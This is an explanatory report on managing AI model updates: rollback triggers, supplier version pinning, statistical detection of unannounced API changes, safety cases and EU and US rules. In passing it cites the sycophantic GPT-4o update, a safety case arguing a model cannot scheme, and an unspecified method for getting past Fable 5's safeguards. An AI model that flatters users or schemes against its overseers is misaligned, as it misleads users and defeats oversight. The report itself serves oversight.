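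These calculations also hold only if the first users resemble the rest. If they are all employees, few will ask about a toddler with a fever. A random sample of users is better. Each person should also stay on the same version throughout, because some faults appear only in long or interrupted conversations.

### Rollback triggers fixed in advance

Before a release begins, the team should decide what would trigger a rollback, because once the change is live, people who have worked on it for weeks may find reasons to give it another day. Amazon's software starts a rollback automatically when an alarm goes off, often before the on-call engineer has started investigating. By comparison, Grok's retired instructions stayed live for 16 hours.

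Google suggests choosing a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that reflect problems users would notice. If the limits are too strict, false alarms will lead staff to ignore or disable the system. For AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists leaks of private data and abnormal patterns of tool use among the possible triggers. The triggers below are suggestions for the medication assistant.

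| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A pharmacist confirms one dangerous dose from the new version | Return everyone to the old version at once, then test whether it makes the same mistake |
| Missing warnings reach the number set beforehand | Roll back |
| Refusals or referrals differ from the old version's by more than two percentage points | Stop widening the release while a pharmacist reads a sample |
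| Some messages have no matching classifier decision | Roll back |
| The monitors stop reporting | Stop widening, and roll back if they aren't working again within an hour |

This table deliberately omits user satisfaction. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* sensibly recommends rolling back a change if satisfaction falls, but a rise in satisfaction should never override another rollback trigger, because users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

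The timing of a release also affects how fast a team can respond to problems. Many teams at Amazon avoid releasing changes on Fridays, in the late afternoon, at night or on holidays, when engineers take longer to reach.

### When rollback fails or adds risk

Knight's staff tried to reverse their change while the erroneous trades were going out. They restored the previous code on the seven servers where the new code was working correctly. The previous code was no longer safe, because incoming orders still carried the reused flag. That flag started the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

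Reversing a change to a chatbot can cause trouble when other code depends on that change. Suppose a new version of a medication assistant puts its warnings in a separate field, and engineers alter the website to display that field in a red box. The old version writes its warnings in the body of the answer and leaves the field empty. If the altered website shows only a short summary of the body, restoring the old assistant without the old website could hide every warning. The engineers have to restore both, which is one reason to save and approve the whole deployed configuration together.

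AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* recommends splitting such a change in two. Engineers first update every server to read both the old and new formats while still writing the old one. After a few days without problems, they switch the servers to writing the new format. They can safely reverse this second step because the restored servers can read both formats. They can't then undo the first step as well, because the servers would be unable to read any data stored in the new format.

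Stored memories can outlast a rollback. If a faulty version of the assistant saved a note that a customer may take eight ibuprofen tablets a day, the restored version will read the note and may repeat it. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory at every change and can restore any snapshot. But restoring last week's snapshot would also delete the record of a penicillin allergy that the customer mentioned yesterday. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) instead separates information that stops being true after a rollback from knowledge worth keeping. A pharmacist should probably decide which medical notes to keep.

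Restoring an agent's software does not reverse actions the agent has already taken. If a new version of the assistant orders the wrong medicine for 40 people, the orders will still arrive after the old version is restored. ChronoMem doesn't attempt to undo effects on outside services. Of 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, and even fewer dealt with effects such as payments or deletions. An operator can limit the damage by holding orders for an hour during the first stage of a release, so that staff can cancel them.

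Sometimes a team cannot reverse a change because the supplier has withdrawn the older model, or because the team kept the old prompt but not the classifier settings that went with it. For these cases, staff need to approve a reduced service beforehand, such as having the assistant show the official leaflets without generated answers.

The older version may also be worse in other ways. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested a partial rollback that sent the old model the 10% of requests judged most likely to go wrong. For one update of Google's Gemma model, this raised the score on a coding test by 1.8 percentage points. Two other updates showed no clear gain, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. Before a release, the owner should list the known faults that a rollback would bring back, so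 that whoever is on call doesn't have to work them out.

A rehearsal exposes many of these problems. Amazon's engineers run realistic traffic through a test system while they put the new version on about half the servers, then on all of them, and then reverse the process. They began doing this in steps after updating every test server at once had hidden a fault that appeared only when two versions ran together. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the GPT-4o update, so teams should also time the rehearsal and judge how much harm could occur before a reversal finishes.

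Rolling back a change doesn't correct the bad answers people have already received. If the log records which version produced each answer, the medication assistant's owner can find everyone who was told a wrong dose and ask a pharmacist to contact them.

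## Handling model updates made by a supplier

Many companies rent a model instead of running their own. The supplier keeps the model on its servers, and customers reach it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. If the medication assistant ran on a rented model, its owner could still review every edit to her prompt, classifier and website. But she couldn't hold back a change the supplier made to the model, and she might never hear about it.

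### What a pinned name fixes

Suppliers often offer the same model under two names. An alias, such as gpt-4o, points to whichever version the supplier currently prefers. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should keep pointing to one version. Version pinning means putting the dated name in the product's settings, so that users get a new version only when somebody edits that setting. The owner can review the edit like any other model update. An owner who uses the alias in effect approves every future version in advance.

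Pinning a model by name doesn't hold constant everything that shapes its answers. The supplier may add instructions, screen messages with classifiers and change its servers, all under the same name. For example, Anthropic put a new cybersecurity classifier in front of Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, but the model's name stayed the same.

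Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested how consistently pinned model names refer to the same configuration. One of OpenAI's older interfaces returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they sent an identical request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints each, and each returned its most common fingerprint less than 19% of the time.

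A new fingerprint doesn't prove that a model's behaviour changed. It may only mean that a different server handled the request, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers. But customers can't use it to confirm that they are still getting the configuration they tested. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

### Retirement and sudden withdrawal

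Pinning a version only postpones a change, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI withdrew four older text models in January 2024 and offered a single replacement for all of them. The four ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, so the replacement can't have closely matched all of them.

A supplier can also keep accepting a model's name after retiring the model. In January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. It recorded the change in its public changelog, but a customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept receiving answers with no error message. The owner should ask her supplier whether requests for a retired model will fail or be redirected. For a medical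 product failure is safer, because her software can detect it and switch to an approved reduced service.

Sometimes a supplier withdraws a model without notice. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, with immediate effect. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A customer with no tested alternative would have had to do without the model for nearly three weeks or switch to one it hadn't reviewed.

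### Reviewing an announced update

A supplier's release notes for a new version are a useful start for the technical basis and the list of hazards. They can't replace the owner's tests, because the supplier has never run the new version with her system prompt, leaflets and classifier.

We inferred the timetable below from the procedures for the operator's own changes. We assumed that the supplier will retire the old version in 90 days.

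| Days left | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| 90 | Records the notice and the retirement date, and writes the hazard page |
| 85 to 60 | Runs both versions through the regression tests on the whole deployed configuration |
| 60 to 50 | Revises the prompt or classifier threshold if necessary, retests and seeks approval |
| 50 to 30 | Releases the new version in stages |
| 30 to 0 | Runs the new version for everyone, with the old one still available for a rollback |
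| 0 | Deletes the rollback to the old version and puts an approved fallback in its place |

When a supplier updates a model, the person who maintains the system prompt should test the new model with the old prompt before editing the prompt, so that they can tell whether the new model or the edit caused any decline.

She should also save a large set of the old version's answers before the supplier withdraws it. Nobody will be able to run that version again, so those answers will be the only baseline for checking whether the assistant has got worse.

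If the new version fails her tests, the deadline is not a reason to lower the pass mark. She can ask for an extension, try another supplier or show only the official leaflets until she has a version that passes.

### Detecting unannounced changes

Some changes arrive without notice, and the supplier may not know about them. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model. Researchers have developed several ways for customers to detect such changes without access to the supplier's systems. Each compares an earlier sample of the model's output with a later one and estimates whether chance could explain the difference.

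**Log-probability tracking** uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the single letter "x", asked for a one-token reply and recorded these log probabilities.

The values vary slightly even if nobody has changed the model, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. The researchers therefore averaged them over many requests and calculated

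*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later samples, and *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared. To find out whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, software repeatedly shuffles all the requests into two random groups and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

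The researchers tested the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models. It had a 91.5% chance of rating a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, compared with 50% for guessing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the removal of one in every 1,024 of a model's internal numbers. It was much weaker at detecting LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that takes little computation and alters the model very little.

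At GPT-4.1's prices, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is the address at which a provider serves a particular model.)

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Testing an unchanged model once a day at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year on average, so they used a much stricter rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 requests with the previous 24, and they counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

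Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. This is partly because hosts of open-weight models accounted for about three-quarters of the monitoring time. But these hosts also had a higher rate, about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. The 0.3 figure is based on only three changes.

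The researchers could not confirm how many of the 37 detected changes were real. They asked four providers about some of the earlier ones, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so the false-alarm rate for real endpoints is unknown. The strict detection rule probably also missed many small changes. One of the 37 seems to have been superficial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

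The study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 fingerprints for that version a few months later. The two periods don't overlap, but the contrast supports the view that many fingerprints reflect different servers rather than different behaviour.

**Border-input testing** works without log probabilities. A border input is a prompt for which two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, so the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other, even at a temperature near zero.

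At a low temperature, a small change to a model can greatly change how often it picks a token. When two tokens are tied, the model picks each half the time. If an update lowers one token's score by 0.05, the model picks that token less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, it still picks it 49% of the time, and nobody would notice the difference.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of the 131 inexpensive endpoints they tested. For each endpoint they monitored, they took 50 reference samples of up to five border inputs, then three new samples of each input every day.

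Three samples of one border input are not enough to trust. If *k* tokens are exactly tied, and the tester takes *n*₁ samples before and *n*₂ after, the chance of a false alarm from a token that happens not to appear is at most

*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂.

With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three new ones, the chance of a false alarm is 25%. With ten new samples, it falls to 0.2%. The researchers reduced false alarms by averaging over the border inputs and counting only changes that lasted at least four days.

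The method scored 0.9 in laboratory tests, and hourly monitoring with it costs $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it found eight changes across 53 real endpoints. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, the redirected Mistral model, but the other seven are unconfirmed.

**Comparing text samples** needs nothing except ordinary answers. Dima and colleagues had OpenAI models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features such as word count, emotional tone and how predictable another model found the text. For each feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

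*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of texts that score *x* or less.

To imitate a supplier moving some of its traffic to another model, the researchers mixed text from two models. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the test detected a difference of four or five percentage points in the mixture but missed one of a single point. The two models, both now obsolete, differed considerably, so a slightly retrained model would be harder to detect. The test raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself, but five such comparisons are too few to estimate a rate. Testing many features also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 40% for ten independent features tested at the 5% level unless the operator makes each test stricter.

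| Method | What it needs | Sensitivity | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | One step of ordinary fine-tuning | $0.14 a year | Unknown on real endpoints |
| Border-input testing | A low temperature setting and a visible first token | Nearly as good as log-probability tracking | $2.20 a year, or about $0.50 on cheap endpoints | 25% for one input and three samples, far lower with more |
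| Comparing text samples | Ordinary answers | A shift of four or five points in a mixture of two models | Roughly $20 to $75 per sample of 22,000 texts | None in five comparisons |

The first two costs assume one round of requests an hour. The third is arithmetic from the number of tokens, at $12 per million.

All three methods detect a change, but they can't show whether it made the model less safe. An alarm might mean that the model now gives wrong doses or that the supplier has bought new hardware. The methods can also miss important changes. A monitor that sends only the letter "x" would probably have missed the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic introduced in July 2026, because that letter would not trigger it.

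The owner therefore also needs a small set of safety questions that she can run every day through the same API account as her product. Some should be harmless but close to what the supplier's classifiers block, such as how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. If any of these checks raises an alarm, she should run the full regression tests.

### Whether an old test result still applies

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that an evaluation loses its meaning for later users if nobody can identify the configuration it evaluated. A published safety result makes two claims. The first is that some configuration passed the test. The second is that people who use the same model name will reach that configuration. If *r*(*i*, *c*) is the configuration that name *i* leads to in context *c*, the second claim requires that

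*r*(*i*, *c*) = *s*

for every context in which people will rely on the result, where *s* is the configuration that was tested. Contexts include different dates, regions and types of account.

If a supplier updates a model without changing its name, a researcher who can't reproduce a result won't know whether the original was wrong or the system has changed. An auditor has to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every answer as possibly coming from an untested system. OpenAI's model, for example, was called GPT-4o before, during and after the faulty update that made it more sycophantic.

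The argument would be too strict if every new server broke the link. Ristea and Mavroudis avoid this by counting only "materially different" configurations, but then somebody has to decide which differences are material. As with replacement in kind, that decision depends on a written specification. An old result also keeps some value as evidence. If the owner repeats 300 of her old questions and gets similar results, she has reason to think her other old results still hold.

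A stronger solution would be for the supplier to run the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact configuration. This would need the supplier's cooperation and equipment that doesn't yet exist at commercial scale. For now, the owner can record the date, model name, region, account type and any fingerprint with every test.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

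Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new safeguards in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using one model's answers to train another) and frontier model development (building the most advanced language models). Only the safeguards on frontier model development were hidden. Willison (2026) quoted the system card's original wording, that they "will not be visible to the user".

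The hidden safeguards also worked differently from the visible ones. When a request triggered a visible safeguard, Anthropic sent it to a weaker model and told the user. When a request concerned, for example, the equipment for training a large model, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made it less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. The original card ruled out any switch to another model, although Futurism described this as quietly moving people to less powerful models. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the original hidden safeguards modified Claude's capabilities while it ran.

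Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but on page 13 of a 319-page document. Individual answers carried no notice that the safeguard had acted. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests.

Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the decision the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The company's apps now visibly send flagged requests to another model. Its main API blocks them by default and returns a reason, though developers can choose an automatic fallback.

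Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it. A hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and the company could release it sooner. Anthropic warned that with visible safeguards, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

This case involved a restriction, and it shows why customers need notice of restrictions as well as loosened safeguards. Suppose the medication assistant's supplier secretly weakened answers about toxic chemicals. A parent who asked how many tablets were dangerous might get a vague answer. The owner would see her scores fall and might spend weeks rewriting her prompt. If the API instead blocked the question and returned a reason, her website could show the poison-advice number at once.

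Hidden limits also make comparisons unreliable. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on frontier model development before the reversal was testing a deliberately weakened model, possibly without knowing it.

### Workable notice terms

Suppliers have good reasons not to announce everything in advance. A detailed description of a new filter can help people get round it. If someone has found a way past a safeguard, delaying the fix for two weeks so that customers can retest leaves more time for people to exploit it. Suppliers also change their servers so often that a separate notice for each change would make the important ones hard to spot.

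These reasons justify withholding details or giving notice late, but they don't justify giving no notice. For example, Anthropic trained its July classifier to block a method Amazon researchers had found for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. It announced the classifier on 30 June, a day before the model returned, and warned that it would flag harmless coding requests more often. Customers could learn what to watch for from the announcement, but attackers couldn't learn how to carry out the method. However, Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, and one day was too short for a proper retest.

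The terms below are suggestions. They go further than a general promise to announce even subtle updates, like OpenAI's, and they are separate from any legal duty to reassess a product.

| Change | When to give notice | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| An alias will point to a new version | 14 days before | The new version's dated name, so that customers can test it |
| A pinned version will retire | 90 days before | The retirement date, and whether the old name will fail or redirect |
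| A planned loosening or tightening of a safeguard | 14 days before, with access for testing | The topics affected and the expected change in refusals |
| An urgent security fix | When it takes effect, with a fuller account within a week | The topics affected, and whether harmless requests may be blocked |
| New hardware or serving software | In a public changelog | The date |
| The supplier blocks, limits or reroutes a request | In the response itself | The reason, and which model answered |

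The contract should also require the supplier to confirm, within two working days of a customer's request, whether something changed on a particular date. The supplier needn't reveal what changed, since a yes or no is enough for the owner to decide whether to look for the fault in her own system first.

A small customer may be unable to negotiate any of this, but it can still choose between suppliers partly on their notice terms, or run an open-weight model on its own servers, where nobody else can replace it. Running its own model would also make the customer responsible for every safeguard the supplier used to provide.

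## Updating safety documents and meeting legal duties

A new version can be live on every server while the documents still describe the old one. The next person to change the system will start from those documents, which is why OSHA makes correcting the safety information and operating procedures part of the change. Suppose the medication assistant's 100-word limit has been live for a month, but its technical description still lists the usual answer length as 250 words. An engineer who relied on that description would set the threshold for a new output classifier using much longer texts than users see.

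### The documents that need correcting

A model update can make five kinds of document outdated. The system card summarises what the system does, how it performed in tests and where it is weak. The safety case gives the reasons for believing the system is safe enough. The test baseline holds the results used for comparison in the next regression test, and the change log lists every change in order. The operator instructions cover what engineers, pharmacists and support staff should expect and what they should do when something goes wrong.

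A smaller edit requires fewer updates. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt requires a log entry and a new baseline, but the system card can stay as it is.

People who use a system every day learn from experience when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes users who can't tell why the same input now produces a different output. Sometimes nobody recorded the reason, and sometimes a clinician treating an emergency has no time to read it. Announcing every change would overload people, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds for which changes each group hears about. They illustrate this with a medical example but haven't tested whether it helps users. For the medication assistant, the pharmacists who read a weekly sample need to know that answers are now shorter and must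 still include the time between doses, but they don't need to know about a move to another server.

### A usable change record

Paragraph (l) of OSHA's standard doesn't prescribe a form for the record. The fields below are inferred from the matters that paragraph lists and from the incidents at AI companies. Someone who has never met the team should be able to reconstruct the decision from the completed record.

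| Field | Entry for the 100-word limit |
|---|---|
| Owner and change number | The product's owner, change 214 |
| What changed | The exact sentence added to the prompt, and the hash of the configuration before and after |
| Purpose and prediction | Customers find 250 words hard to read on a phone. At least 95% of answers should stay within the limit. |
| Review tier | Full, because no existing test looked for missing warnings |
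| Hazards and tests | The hazard page, the questions, the grading instructions and every result, including failed attempts |
| Decision | The pharmacist refused the first version because dose intervals were missing. The pharmacist and the engineer approved the second. |
| Assumptions | Nothing else, such as a disclaimer, uses up the 100 words |
| Other systems that use the output | The summary box on the website |
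| Release | The stages, the time each server received the change, and the configuration to restore if it fails |
| Documents corrected | The name, new version number and date of each |
| Closed | The date, and the person who checked the corrected documents |

Refused versions belong in the record because without them a team can't show how many attempts a change needed. The record stays open until somebody has checked every document. A manager can then count the changes that have been live for more than, say, ten working days and still have an open record.

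### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The medication assistant's owner might claim that the assistant refers at least 99 of every 100 questions about small children to a pharmacist. Her evidence is a set of test results. Her argument is that the test questions resemble what parents ask, so the results should hold for real users. If that argument is wrong, the test results may be accurate and still not support the claim.

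Engineers developed safety cases for things like aircraft, whose software stays fixed after certification. AI systems change too often for that, so Lee and colleagues propose a "continuous-evolution pattern", in which the team revises the case with each version. The main claim becomes that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Four things support it:

- the team followed a formal change procedure and can reverse the update;
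- the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests;
- measurements from live use stay within limits set beforehand;
- a log shows that people checked and approved the revised case.

Lee and colleagues' proposal is a sensible outline for now, but its standard for comparing a new version with the old one is weak. It requires "no statistically significant degradation", which a very small test would usually satisfy, so the owner's one-point limit for missing warnings is a better standard. Lee and colleagues also didn't try the pattern on an actual update. Their case study compared an AI system for assessing government tenders with human reviewers on 200 synthetic cases.

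An update removes the support for some claims in a safety case, though it doesn't necessarily make them false. This table shows the inferred effect of a new main model on the medication assistant's safety case.

| Claim | Evidence | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives the leaflet's dose, includes warnings and refers questions about small children | The old model's test answers | Unsupported until the team repeats the tests |
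| The input classifier blocks dangerous messages | Test messages sent to the classifier | Still supported, because users' messages haven't changed |
| The output classifier catches dangerous answers | The old model's answers | Unsupported, because the new model may phrase the same content differently |
| Nobody can release an unapproved configuration alone | Failed attempts to release an unsigned version | Still supported if the release software is the same |
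| The team can restore the previous version within an hour | A timed rehearsal | Unsupported until the team rehearses again, and false once the supplier retires the old model |

A safety case can also go out of date between updates. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. The reviewers recommended asking how long a safety case stays valid and why, because they worried that the developer was working to add many of the abilities that would undermine the argument. They also wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, rather than rely on an expiry date alone. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular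 test will not reach the dangerous level either.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. The medication assistant would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs such an assessment. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself.

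A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment under Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, even if the current user keeps using the modified system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes such a modification as a change, made after the system is on the market, that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

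The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* is slightly broader, because it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on the provider's duties.

These duties don't apply to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The Omnibus also amended Article 43. The Commission's page doesn't yet show the new wording, so a provider should check the amended law before relying on paragraph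 4.

Whether a prompt or classifier edit counts is unsettled, and the Commission was still preparing its guidance in June 2026. Schnurr, writing for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, suggested that the guidance list the kinds of change that could affect compliance, including revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, reconfigured filters and altered safety thresholds. He also gives the example of an HR department that lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants through the supplier's settings page. This may change the risk to applicants even though nobody has changed the code or the training data.

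Whether a change needs a new assessment depends largely on what the first one covered. If the medication assistant's owner had assessed classifier thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, moving from 0.5 to 0.55 would be a planned change, but moving to 0.7 would not. The FDA approves similar change control plans for medical devices. A broad first assessment takes more work but avoids later ones. A new assessment can also reuse earlier test results, because the EU's general product guidance doesn't require companies to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect.

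The definition works less well when systems depend on one another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and a second uses the score to set alarm levels on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its scores under a plan it declared in advance, so it makes no substantial modification. The ward system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, and its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. The change record has a field for other systems that use the output so that reviewers can catch this problem.

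It is also unclear whether the Act exempts staged releases. It exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions", and Schnurr notes that comparing versions on real users could count as either. It would be prudent to finish any required assessment before even 1% of users receive the new version.

### General-purpose models and frontier developers

Separate EU duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Editing a prompt requires no training, and fine-tuning a large model on customers' questions uses far less than a third. The test does not measure how dangerous a modification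 is, and the small models that Chen and colleagues quantised became much less safe with very little extra training.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires signatories to keep a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will test for and respond to dangerous capabilities. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) summarises the rules for revising the framework. Signatories must reassess it at least every twelve months, attach a changelog stating how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The code also requires them to update a model's own safety report if a change materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Switching off a classifier could therefore require an updated report even if the framework stayed the same.

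California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the Act, a large frontier developer that materially modifies its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to review their safety framework every year and publish material changes. A pharmacy chain that rents a model would not be a frontier developer under either law.

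### HITRUST's change-control requirement

An online draft from HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, requires companies to document, test and approve changes to AI models before deployment, in line with their ordinary software change policy. A company that moves to a newer version of a supplier's model must also obtain and review the release notes. The HITRUST draft is the closest of these rules to OSHA's, and it covers suppliers' models as well as a company's own.

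The requirement refers to changes in models, so it doesn't clearly cover a prompt edit. A safety classifier is itself a model, so retraining one should count, but changing its threshold might not. Companies could cover prompt and threshold changes in their own software change policies.

The last column of this table is inference, and the medication assistant's owner should ask a lawyer about her own case.

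| Rule | Who must comply | Trigger | In force? | Would a prompt or classifier edit count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, including companies that substantially modify a system | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Possibly, especially if it weakens a safeguard |
| EU guidelines on modified general-purpose models | Companies that modify another company's model | Using more than about a third of the original training compute | The underlying duties have applied since August 2025 | No |
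| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Signatories with the most capable models | A framework update, or a change that undermines a model's safety report | Yes, for signatories | Only if it materially undermines the report |
| California's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers for framework changes, and frontier developers for model reports | A material change to the framework, or a new or substantially modified model | Since 1 January 2026 | Rarely, unless it breaks a commitment in the framework or substantially modifies the model |
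| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A material change to the framework | From 1 January 2027 | Rarely, for the same reason |
| HITRUST | Companies whose HITRUST assessment includes AI security | A new model or model version | Through certification, not law | A retrained classifier should, but a prompt edit might not |

### How much oversight an update needs

These rules leave many routine updates unregulated. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post by the non-profit The Future Society on the OECD.AI website, proposes a middle course. The post gives its authors' views, not the OECD's. The Future Society analysed 143 changelogs that five large developers published between October 2023 and January 2025, and judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase large-scale risks by adding features, improving capabilities or reaching more users. Only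 4.8% focused on safety.

The 61.1% figure is easy to overstate. It counts updates that could increase risk, and the analysis treats even launching an app on iPhones as an expansion that needs a comprehensive risk assessment. The analysis also couldn't include updates that developers never announced.

Under the proposal, updates that add capabilities, features or platforms would need that full assessment. Minor performance improvements would need a simpler one or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements. However, it is hard to decide which updates are minor before anyone has tested them. The post cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as a warning, but OpenAI's release notes had described its changes as subtle, so a developer could honestly have called it minor. Safety improvements also need review. Anthropic's July 2026 classifier was a safety improvement, but it flagged more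 harmless coding requests. Tiers based on what existing tests can detect, like the medication assistant's, avoid some of this guesswork.

### When developers revise their own rules

A developer's safety framework determines which tests later models will undergo. Changing it is like rewriting the management-of-change procedure, because loosening one sentence can weaken every later review.

Zhu measured how openly developers describe these revisions, using 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions, tracing 710 commitments, and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. For each material change, Zhu assessed whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

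Eight of the pairs came with such an account, and they contained *M* = 392 material changes. The account failed to identify *S* = 118 of them at all. For another *P* = 134 it gave only a general description, for instance that the company had made its requirements less prescriptive. Zhu therefore reported two rates of silent revision,

strict = (*S* + *P*) / *M* = 64% and lenient = *S* / *M* = 30%.

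The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research originally referred to substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over 2020 to 2024 rates. The new version dropped the number and the dates, though the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". In its first framework, OpenAI committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this change.

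Developers weakened, removed or moved 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. The share falls to about 48% when the 173 new commitments are included, so the frameworks didn't simply shrink. Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, with strict silent rates of 70% and 52% respectively. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight pairs that had an account.

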